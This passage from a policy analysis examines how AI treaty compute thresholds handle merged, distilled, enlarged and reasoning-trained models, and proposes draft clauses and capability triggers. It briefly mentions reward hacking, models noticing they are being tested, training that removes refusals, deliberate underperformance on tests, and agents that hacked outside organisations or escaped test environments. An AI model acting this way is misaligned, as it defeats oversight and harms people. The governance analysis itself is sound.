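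Merging works less well when the models have diverged more. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists from one 35-billion-parameter model, using heavy fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Averaging the specialists recovered only 24.1% of their average gain over the original model, adding task vectors recovered 37.1%, and TIES recovered 42.3%. The averaged model was worse than the original at general reasoning and at business tasks that required tools.

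### Searching for the best mixture

Developers often try many mixtures and keep the one that scores best. At the Canadian company Cohere, separate teams trained experts in areas such as code, safety and multilingual text, all starting from the same instruction-following model. According to the company's report, *Command A* (2025), staff chose each expert's weight by hand and by brute-force search. Cohere tried more complex methods but found no significant improvement over a weighted average. It merged the experts once after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, then trained the result further to fix faults and match what people preferred.

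Cohere also averages checkpoints (saved copies) from a single training run, and models that differ only in their random seed. A treaty that counted every such merge as a new model would create a lot of paperwork.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a corporate language model whose developers ran reinforcement learning separately for three kinds of task, because training on all three together had made the model worse at following instructions. They then combined the three models with a curved form of averaging called SLERP, using a grid search to choose separate mixing values for different groups of weights within each layer. *AutoMerge* (2026) extends automated search to the choice of merging method.

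Most of the cost of a search is in testing the candidates. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 merges of a model with 111 billion parameters on 10 million tokens each. Using 2ND for running a model:

1,000 × 2 × (1.11 × 10^11) × 10^7 ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP

This is thousands of times less than the compute behind a frontier model, though far more than the averaging itself takes.

### Specialist branches that developers join later

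Developers now often plan from the start to train several specialist branches from one checkpoint, then join them by merging, routing or distillation.

Merging works well for short branches. Meta trained four specialist branches of its small model MobileLLM-Pro for a few hundred steps each, then averaged them. On four of five benchmarks listed in the *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025), the merged model beat the best branch. On the trivia test, for example, it scored 40.18, compared with 40.07 for the best branch and 36.61 for the model before branching.

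Routing keeps the specialists' weights separate and trains a small router to decide which specialists to use. This avoids blending weights that conflict, but the combined model needs more memory. *KALAVAI* (2026) tested routing with specialists in code, science and fiction, using models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well routing would work for frontier models.

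Several developers have recently chosen distillation for large models. DeepSeek trained separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them all into one model, according to its *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and lists similar work by other developers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, each with 250 billion parameters.

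Developers can also combine merging with distillation. Liang and colleagues averaged the six specialists and the shared parent, then trained the merged model with the specialists as teachers. The final model recovered 97.0% of the average gain, compared with 24.1% for averaging alone. When they skipped the averaging and distilled straight into the parent, recovery after the main training stage fell from 91.3% to 71.4%. The better starting point in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) was also a merge, which closed 67% of the gap to a set of multimodal specialists before any distillation.

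Liang and colleagues used 585 H100 GPU-hours to join the branches, or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is less than a tenth of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold and slightly below the 10^21 floor in the clause proposed for students. Nearly all the compute used to make such a model went into training the shared parent and the branches, so a treaty has to count that training compute.

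### Starting a large model from a small one

Because part of an enlarged model is already trained, it learns faster than a model of the same size that starts from random weights. Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates that this saves between 20% and 76% of training compute. The named models behind their range are small and old:

| Model | Type | Compute saved | Year of the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
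| GPT2-Medium | Language | 22.5% | 2023 |
| BERT-Base | Language | 33–45% | 2023–2024 |
| GPT-Base | Language | 59.9% | 2023 |
| DeiT-B | Image recognition | 76.4% | 2023 |

The lower end of the range comes from a 2022 experiment that saved up to 22%. BERT was released in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019, and GPT2-Medium has about 350 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The 76% comes from an image model, so the highest figure in the table for language models is about 60%.

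Pistillo and Villalobos propose halving the EU's threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP for enlarged models, or lowering it to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest saving. The evidence is too limited to justify writing either number into a treaty. A 50% saving also equals only about nine months of algorithmic improvement at the rate cited earlier, and a fixed threshold already fails to adjust for that improvement in every kind of model.

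Enlarging a model can fall outside percentage rules, which is a stronger reason for a treaty to mention it. In the earlier example, doubling a 70-billion-parameter model and training it on another trillion tokens took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the original model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the addition is 13% of that, below both the EU's one third and the 15% proposed for fine-tuning, even though the new model is twice as large.

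### How the existing texts treat these models

A plain average is probably not a "training run" under the MIRI draft, because the definition refers to "gradient-based or other search/learning methods" and an average applies a fixed formula. A search over mixtures fits that definition much better, because it looks for the weights that score best. The same merged model could therefore be the product of a training run or not, depending on how its maker chose the proportions.

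This makes little practical difference, because the search in the example took 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP and the draft allows runs below 10^22 without oversight. Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, trains three branches from it with 9 × 10^22 each, and averages them. Each run is within its limit, but the merged model took a total of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the limit for a single run. The cumulative clause proposed earlier would not prevent this, because it applies only before a training run begins.

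The MIRI draft also doesn't specify whether an old public model becomes a new model when a developer enlarges it. The developer could claim that it does and that further training is therefore pre-training, which would raise the compute limit from the 10^23 FLOP allowed for post-training to 10^24 FLOP.

The European Commission's counting rule, described earlier, covers both merging and enlargement but doesn't mention parent models with a common ancestor. It doesn't count the compute used to train distillation teachers, so a provider can apparently leave out most of its branches' compute if it joins them by distillation, but must count it if it averages them.

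The one-third rule for downstream modifiers also suits merging poorly. A company that merges two public models uses almost no compute of its own, so it would not become a provider unless the Commission counted one parent model's training compute as part of the modification. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered merges involving a model already above its threshold, since it covered copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning". As with fine-tuning, it would apparently not have covered models that started below the threshold.

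### Counting a shared ancestor once

Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then trains two branches from it with 1.5 × 10^24 each. Each branch has a total of 9.5 × 10^24, just below a notification threshold of 10^25. If the company merges them, there are two ways to work out the total:

- Adding the parents' totals: 9.5 × 10^24 + 9.5 × 10^24 = 1.9 × 10^25
- Counting the base once: 8 × 10^24 + 1.5 × 10^24 + 1.5 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25

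The lower figure is correct because only 1.1 × 10^25 operations took place. Both figures are above the threshold here, but if each branch had used 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the parents' totals would add up to 1.7 × 10^25 and the correct total would be 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The error is larger when a developer averages checkpoints from one run. Adding the totals of ten late checkpoints from a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would give nearly 9 × 10^25.

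For parents that share one base, subtracting the extra copies of the base gives the right answer. A more general method also works for merges of merges, such as Cohere's:

total = Σ c(r), for every run r behind at least one parent

c(r) is the number of operations in run r. A run behind several parents appears only once in the sum.

This total measures past training, and a plain average may be much less capable than a model trained with that much compute, as the 24.1% recovery shows. A drafter could scale each branch's compute by its share in the mixture, which would give 9.5 × 10^24 for an equal merge of the two branches. But a short distillation run can recover most of what averaging lost, so counting the branches in full is safer.

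### Wording and records

A treaty could add three sentences to the cumulative clause:

*A merged model's total is the sum of the operations in every training run behind any of the models whose weights it combines, with each run counted once, plus any operations used to choose the combination. If a developer, alone or with partners, trains branches from one model and uses them to teach another descendant of that model, the branches' runs count toward the student's total. An enlarged model keeps the total of the model it came from, and if that model predates the Agreement, further training counts as post-training.*

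The threshold rules should apply to whoever makes the merged model, before they use or release it. Applied to the two branches, the clause removes the advantage of joining them by distillation:

| How the company joins the branches | EU guidelines | Proposed clause |
|---|---|---|
| Averages their weights | 1.1 × 10^25 or 1.9 × 10^25, depending on the reading | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Distils both into a copy of the base | About 8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

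The sentence on branches is narrower than a rule that adds every teacher's compute. It applies only when teacher and student share an ancestor and the developer or its partners trained the teachers, so the compute figures are available. It would not affect the school's homework helper.

A single total passed on with each model isn't enough to apply the clause. If someone knows only that two models took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged total could be anywhere from 9.5 × 10^24, if they are copies of one model, to 1.9 × 10^25, if they share nothing. Each model therefore needs a list of the runs behind it, with four entries for each run:

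- an identification number
- the number of operations
- a digital fingerprint of the weights at the start
- a digital fingerprint of the weights at the end

The maker of a merged model combines the parents' lists, removes duplicates and adds its own entry for the merge. If a list is missing, the maker should add the parents' totals in full, which gives developers a reason to keep records. Companies that want to keep their compute secret could file the lists with the treaty's technical body, which would add up the compute and report only whether the merged model is above a threshold.

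Hobbyists who merge public models would also have to check. Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, if the count for old models started at zero, merging twenty Llama variants that each had 5 × 10^20 FLOP of new training would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22, and merging two hundred would reach the ban at 10^23. Few people have reason to merge that many, since Wang and colleagues found little further gain after five or six. Inspectors who monitor chips would be unlikely to notice a merge of any size, so enforcement would depend on the lists and on comparing weights.

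## Account for capability gained after pre-training or at run time

Under the clauses proposed so far, a register would hold a correct compute total for most models, including merged and distilled ones. That total can still be a poor guide to ability, because some kinds of training add much more ability per FLOP than others. A model can also improve after training, when its user lets it work for longer or connects it to other software. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

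### What reasoning training adds

Developers train reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as a sum or a program that has to pass a test. The model writes out its working, and over many rounds it learns to try several approaches and check its own work. A long attempt may produce only one signal, right or wrong, whereas pre-training corrects the model at every token. Reinforcement learning therefore provides little information per FLOP, but it can still produce large gains when the pre-trained model already has most of the knowledge it needs.

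In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind compared two OpenAI models, the reasoning model o1 and the ordinary model GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, but this figure is a guess, because OpenAI had not disclosed the amount or even confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o. The comparison also used o1's "high" setting, which makes the model generate more reasoning before it answers, so some of the gain came from run-time compute. Epoch AI adds that the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if OpenAI had used it for more pre-training, which is a plausible judgement but not an experimental result.

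DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because the scores come from one model at two points in its training. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 71%, or from about 3 to 21 of the contest's 30 problems, over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that this took one fifth of the compute used to pre-train the base model. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the reinforcement learning took about 6.6 × 10^23, and the total was just under 4 × 10^24. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not have covered the model before or after the reinforcement learning.

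Anthropic's December 2026 figures show the same thing for more models. The table gives pre-training loss on OpenAI's test data and scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
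|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The nearly equal losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 support Epoch AI's guess that they share a base model. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, likewise reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. GPT-4.5 had better pre-training than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but scored 12 points below o3.

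Total compute can also rank models' capabilities wrongly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop in compute to OpenAI's decision to prioritize post-training because it gave better returns. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index and GPT-4.5 137. If that account is right, a threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered only the weaker model.

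Reasoning models may also have sped up AI progress more widely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. The timing fits only roughly, because OpenAI released the first version of its reasoning model o1 five months after the April change.

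### The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning

At the end of 2024, post-training could still take a very small share of training compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours for post-training, or about 0.2%. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training could not keep growing that fast, because a run that used 10% as much compute as pre-training would match it after one tenfold increase.

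The clearest figures for 2026 come from Cursor, a US coding-tool company that built its Composer 2.5 model from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with public weights. Cursor's own training accounted for about 85% of the model's total compute, according to a company launch graphic described in Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*. That training included further pre-training on code and reinforcement learning. Digital Applied, a marketing firm, reports that post-training for the earlier Composer 1.5 also took more compute than pre-training its base model.

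If Cursor did account for 85% of the compute used to train Composer 2.5, it used 5.7 times as much as the original developer, which is 17 times the amount at which a modifier becomes a provider under the EU's guidelines. Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from, uses 32 billion parameters for each token. If its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the training took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and Composer 2.5's total would be about 1.9 × 10^25. A cumulative rule with a threshold of 10^25 would then cover Composer 2.5 but not Kimi K2.5.

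Cursor didn't have to pay for the original pre-training, so little can be inferred from its figures about the large laboratories. The newsletter Signal to Noise put post-training at 80% of frontier training compute in early 2026, but that figure is hard to check. Research on small models doesn't settle where the share is heading. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which the best share first rises with the budget and then falls. A treaty should therefore ask developers to report their share instead of assuming one.

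Reporting it requires a definition. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the compute into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the weights. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters makes 64 attempts at each of 100,000 problems, writing 10,000 tokens each time, and a second model of the same size scores them:

- Generating the attempts, 2ND: 9.0 × 10^21 FLOP
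- Scoring them, 2ND: 9.0 × 10^21
- Updating the weights, 6ND: 2.7 × 10^22

The updates account for 60% of the total here, and for less if the developer discards some attempts. Inspectors who estimate compute from hardware also need a separate assumption about chip speed for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pre-training. An inspector who assumed 40% for a cluster that ran at 10% would overestimate the run's compute fourfold.

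### Weighting post-training more heavily

A drafter could multiply post-training compute by a weight, w, before adding it to the total:

weighted total = C_pre + w × C_post

To choose w, the drafter needs to know how much extra pre-training would have produced the same gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure for this, the "compute-equivalent gain", which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to match an improvement made without that increase. The 5- to 20-fold estimates mentioned earlier come from this paper, which surveyed techniques such as tool use, better prompts and choosing the best of several answers about a year before o1 appeared.

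If post-training uses a share s of the pre-training compute and has a compute-equivalent gain of G, then:

w = (G − 1) / s

| | G = 5 | G = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1% | 400 | 1,900 |
| s = 20% | 20 | 95 |

The weight given to fine-tuning compute can decide which laws apply to a model. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took an estimated 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A weight of 20 would raise the model's total from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25, while a weight of 400 would raise it to 1.8 × 10^26, past California's threshold. Epoch AI says that researchers still have a poor understanding of how much each use of compute contributes. No law or study has yet supplied a weight that a treaty could adopt.

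Under a constant weight, the last FLOP of reinforcement learning also counts as much as the first, though it probably adds less capability in a model like Composer 2.5, where later training took most of the compute. The same weight would apply to reasoning training and to a hospital supplier's fine-tuning on medical notes, although the supplier's model may gain very little general ability.

Developers would also respond to a weight. If each FLOP of post-training counted 20 times, they would have good reason to put reasoning problems into the pre-training data, or to call a stage "pre-training" when either name would fit. According to 机器之心, Kaplan describes the reverse problem under a limit on pre-training alone, where laboratories would apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller base models and might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage.

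Kaplan thinks heavier reinforcement learning could be more dangerous than more pre-training, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores. In automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This would favour a rule that pushed developers toward pre-training. Kaplan accepts that the evidence is preliminary, and the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

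### A separate limit for post-training

A separate limit on post-training compute avoids the need to assign that compute a weight, and the MIRI draft already has such a limit, at 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used more than six times that amount, so a cumulative version of the limit would have prohibited it.

Smaller runs can still produce strong specialized models. Alibaba used 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the resulting model came close to R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024. That run took about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP if the chips were like the H100 and ran at 10% of peak speed. A limit low enough to prevent it would affect many ordinary projects.

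A low ban could also block safety work, because developers use post-training to make models refuse dangerous requests and behave honestly. Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 would have exceeded the MIRI draft's ceiling. Exempting safety training would be difficult, since the same run often makes a model both more useful and safer. Requiring a review above a given limit is easier to justify than a ban at the same limit, because inspectors can approve a run once they know its purpose.

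### Longer thinking and the conversion problem

A model can use more compute on a question by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by answering many times and keeping the most common answer. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so under the 2ND formula:

- A direct answer of 500 tokens takes 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP.
- An answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes 1.5 × 10^15.
- Sixty-four such answers take 9.5 × 10^16.

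The last figure is about 2,600 times the first, although the weights and the training total are the same.

Pistillo and Villalobos want thresholds to account for inference compute and propose a way to convert it into training compute. Their baseline is "compute-optimal" inference, roughly what an efficiently sized model needs for an ordinary answer. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the baseline usually reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the baseline reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

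If the direct answer is R1's baseline, using sixty-four long answers would multiply its total by at least 100, from 4.1 × 10^24 to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold now in law. With the direct answer, R1 would be below the EU's threshold. A user who downloads the weights can switch between these settings in seconds, so the developer can't know before training which total to report.

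The ranges also leave too much room for dispute. A saving by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 is uncertain by a factor of ten, as large as the gap between the European and Californian thresholds. In one example, Pistillo and Villalobos describe an increase in run-time compute from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP as three orders of magnitude, but it is four. An increase of four orders of magnitude falls between the two ranges they propose, so a regulator would have no stated saving to apply.

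Adding the compute used to serve a model would be simpler but would mostly measure its popularity. After about 2.8 billion long answers, serving R1 would have used as much compute as training it, without making it any more capable.

Limits on hardware offer some control. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of run-time compute may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. Moderate increases would still be possible on smaller ones. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could generate about 64 of R1's long answers a minute at 10% of peak speed. A conversion table would also soon be out of date, because the amount of run-time compute needed for a given task changes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that harder tasks often require more steps, but that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly.

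Tools are even harder to convert into FLOP, because they need no training and may need little extra computation. OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them in Epoch AI's comparison, and Anthropic's Claude Code improves a model's programming by giving it access to files and other software. Some developers now train a model for its tools. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own coding environment. Cursor's Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. A treaty can require developers to record the tools and run-time settings they used when they reported a model's abilities, without converting them into FLOP, which would give a false impression of precision.

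### Efficiency gains and a fixed threshold

Anthropic's training figures show a problem that better counting can't solve. Kaplan mainly credits better algorithms for keeping most 2026 Claude models below 10^26 FLOP. He expects that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table compares these rates with the older estimate that efficiency doubles every nine months.

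| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed in two years to match a 10^26 FLOP model | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (doubling every nine months) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 30 months |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

In about two years and seven months at the sixfold rate, a developer could match a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP while staying under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Lowering the ceiling at the same pace would keep such models illegal, but the ceiling would cover more small developers every year. Barnett warns that if progress continued until a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model, rules based on compute would probably become infeasible. The regime he analyses therefore restricts some AI research as well as training.

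A cap on training compute might itself slow the erosion. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new network design makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Developers limited to 10^24 FLOP might therefore gain less than the sixfold estimate suggests. Nobody has published the data needed to estimate how much less.

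OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories use pre-training loss to set common limits. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because reinforcement learning doesn't affect pre-training loss. A developer could also make the loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how it ends pre-training. Loss also doesn't track capability at a steady rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years, but that growth in the capability index had not sped up as much.

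### Using compute to choose which models to examine

Epoch AI thinks governments can still use a compute metric to identify the models that deserve scrutiny, even if they can't use it to predict exactly what those models can do. It expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most. Reasoning training also works best on a strong base model, so a regulator that knows about the large pre-training runs knows where most of the later gains are possible.

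Kaplan's figures weaken this argument more for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP than for one of 10^25. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect his company more than most because he believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. In backslashN's forum thread, another commenter guessed that this year's improvements had cut the compute a model needs by about a factor of three. If so, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP would now need 10^26, still ten times the lower threshold.

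Frontier developers also remain easy to recognise by their total compute use. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for almost a hundred training runs of 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million each, although much of the money presumably goes toward serving customers. Final training runs use only a minority of a laboratory's research compute, and the rest goes into work such as experiments and synthetic data. A treaty that covers only the largest run therefore leaves out most of the activity that makes the next model more efficient.

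For a treaty that uses compute to select models for review, a clause could combine separate reporting with thresholds that fall:

*Developers report pre-training, reinforcement learning and other post-training separately. Reinforcement learning includes the operations used to generate attempts, score them and update the weights. A model requires review if its total exceeds 10^25 FLOP or if the reinforcement learning in its lineage exceeds 10^23. Each January the technical body divides both figures by three, unless the parties agree on another number.*

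Llama 3.1 405B and probably Composer 2.5 are over the limit on total compute. R1-Zero is under that limit but over the one for reinforcement learning, and Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter model is under both. Dividing the thresholds by three each year matches the slowest rate that Barnett cites, so they might still fall too slowly. Even so, after three years they would fall to 3.7 × 10^23 and 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Alibaba's run would then need a review, and so would any new 8-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, whether or not it could do anything dangerous.

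## Add triggers that do not depend on a compute total

Thresholds that fall every year eventually cover small models that can't do anything dangerous, and they can miss a strong derived model in the meantime. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold. Yet in January 2025 it scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 79.2% scored by OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models then available. A treaty can cover such models by adding triggers based on what a model can do, who made it, which methods they used, and whether they arranged the training to avoid the rules.

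### Capability below the threshold

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that the model has these capabilities. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a provider whose model meets the definition with less compute has the same duties from that moment. But it doesn't have to notify anyone, because notification is currently required only when a provider passes 10^25 FLOP or modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities using more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission may therefore have to find the model on its own.

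Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as one with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute. Later criteria include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Designation adds a model to the systemic-risk category, whereas rebuttal lets a provider contest the presumption that its model belongs there.

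| | Rebuttal | Designation on Annex XIII criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model | Above 10^25 FLOP but weak | Below 10^25 FLOP but strong or widely used |
| Who starts it | The provider, when it notifies | The Commission |
| Who supplies the evidence | The provider | The Commission |
| When duties change | They end when the provider hears that the Commission agrees | They begin when the provider hears of the decision |
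| Later changes | The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially | The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months |

A provider's main evidence for a rebuttal is benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is still in training. The provider can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. Rebuttal would suit some merged models. For example, a company would have a good argument if it averaged two branches with a combined total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and found that the result performed worse than either branch.

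The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold by December 2026. An internal document from that February gave low priority to rules on the designation criteria (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to a new figure, although experts and EU governments had urged it to update the old one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Any designations should be easy to see, because *Article 52* (European Commission) requires a public list of models with systemic risk.

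Designation is especially weak for derived models because the duties apply to a provider, and under the one-third rule DeepSeek would not have become one by fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. To impose duties on DeepSeek, the Commission would have to argue that the fine-tuning changed the model's capabilities significantly despite using little compute. The guidelines allow that argument, since one third is only an indicator, but nobody has tested it.

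The definition also changes over time, because "the most advanced models" improve every year and the Commission says it does not have a fixed level of capability in mind. A model that qualified in 2025 could stop qualifying by 2027 without becoming any less dangerous. This makes sense for a law about the most advanced models, but a treaty that limits capability needs a fixed reference, like the one in SALT II, which compared missiles with those tested by a set date.

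Designation can also come too late. DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it announced the model, and no later designation could have recalled the copies. The EU's rules mostly apply once a provider puts a model on the market, so it is unclear how far they cover models still in testing. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports questions about whether those rules cover models that escape a test environment. A treaty should apply its capability test before release, and also to models that a laboratory uses only internally.

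*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed limits on pre-training loss. As Kaplan describes the idea, each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A member of the evaluation group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thought loss was a much better measure than compute alone. But a limit on pre-training loss would miss the Qwen student, which learned to reason through later fine-tuning.

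A treaty could use a clause like this one instead:

*Before releasing a model or putting it into regular internal use, a developer compares it with the reference model on the tests in the annex. If it performs at or above the level of the reference model on any test, the rules for models above the notification threshold apply, whatever its compute total. Any party may ask the technical body to repeat the tests. The reference model stays the same until the parties agree to change it.*

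If o1 were the reference and the tests included a mathematics contest, the trigger would have covered R1 before its release, but the Qwen student, at 72.6%, would have fallen just short on that test. A mathematics score is weak evidence of what a model can do in cyberattacks or biology, and a developer that wanted a low score could train the model to do badly. The tests have to be known in advance. In August 2026, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Two governments that distrust each other are unlikely to accept that kind of discretion.

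### Lighter duties for models that add no risk

A comparison with an earlier model can also reduce a developer's duties. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a category for "similarly safe or safer models". Under the final version, from July 2025, the developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model", and neither model has to derive from the other. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

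The new model qualifies, separately for each systemic risk, if it meets these conditions:

- The developer can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

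The developer can then skip the independent external evaluation that the Code would otherwise require for that risk. The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

Suppose a laboratory distils its largest model into one a tenth of the size, and the smaller model scores lower on every relevant benchmark. Testing the smaller model as thoroughly as the original would add little, and the laboratory has all the information it needs to compare the two. An outside company that fine-tunes a closed model through an online service usually lacks that information, so the lighter testing route mostly helps original developers.

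The condition on safeguards matters most for fine-tuned models, because someone can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests without raising its score on any test of knowledge. Such a model should not qualify for the lighter treatment. Lightweight tests could also miss the emergent misalignment described earlier. A treaty that adopts this rule should let inspectors repeat the comparison, and should withdraw the lighter treatment if the reference model turns out to be unsafe.

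The category is likely to become more important as more models pass 10^25 FLOP. Artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the Act, cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. According to the site, the Code's safety chapter assumes that about 5 to 15 companies will have systemic-risk duties.

### Rules that follow the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. If a company's duties depended on its spending or revenue, it could not avoid them by splitting a training run or distilling a model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model with public weights, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. That is well below the EU's threshold, but any sensible test of size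 would cover its developer.

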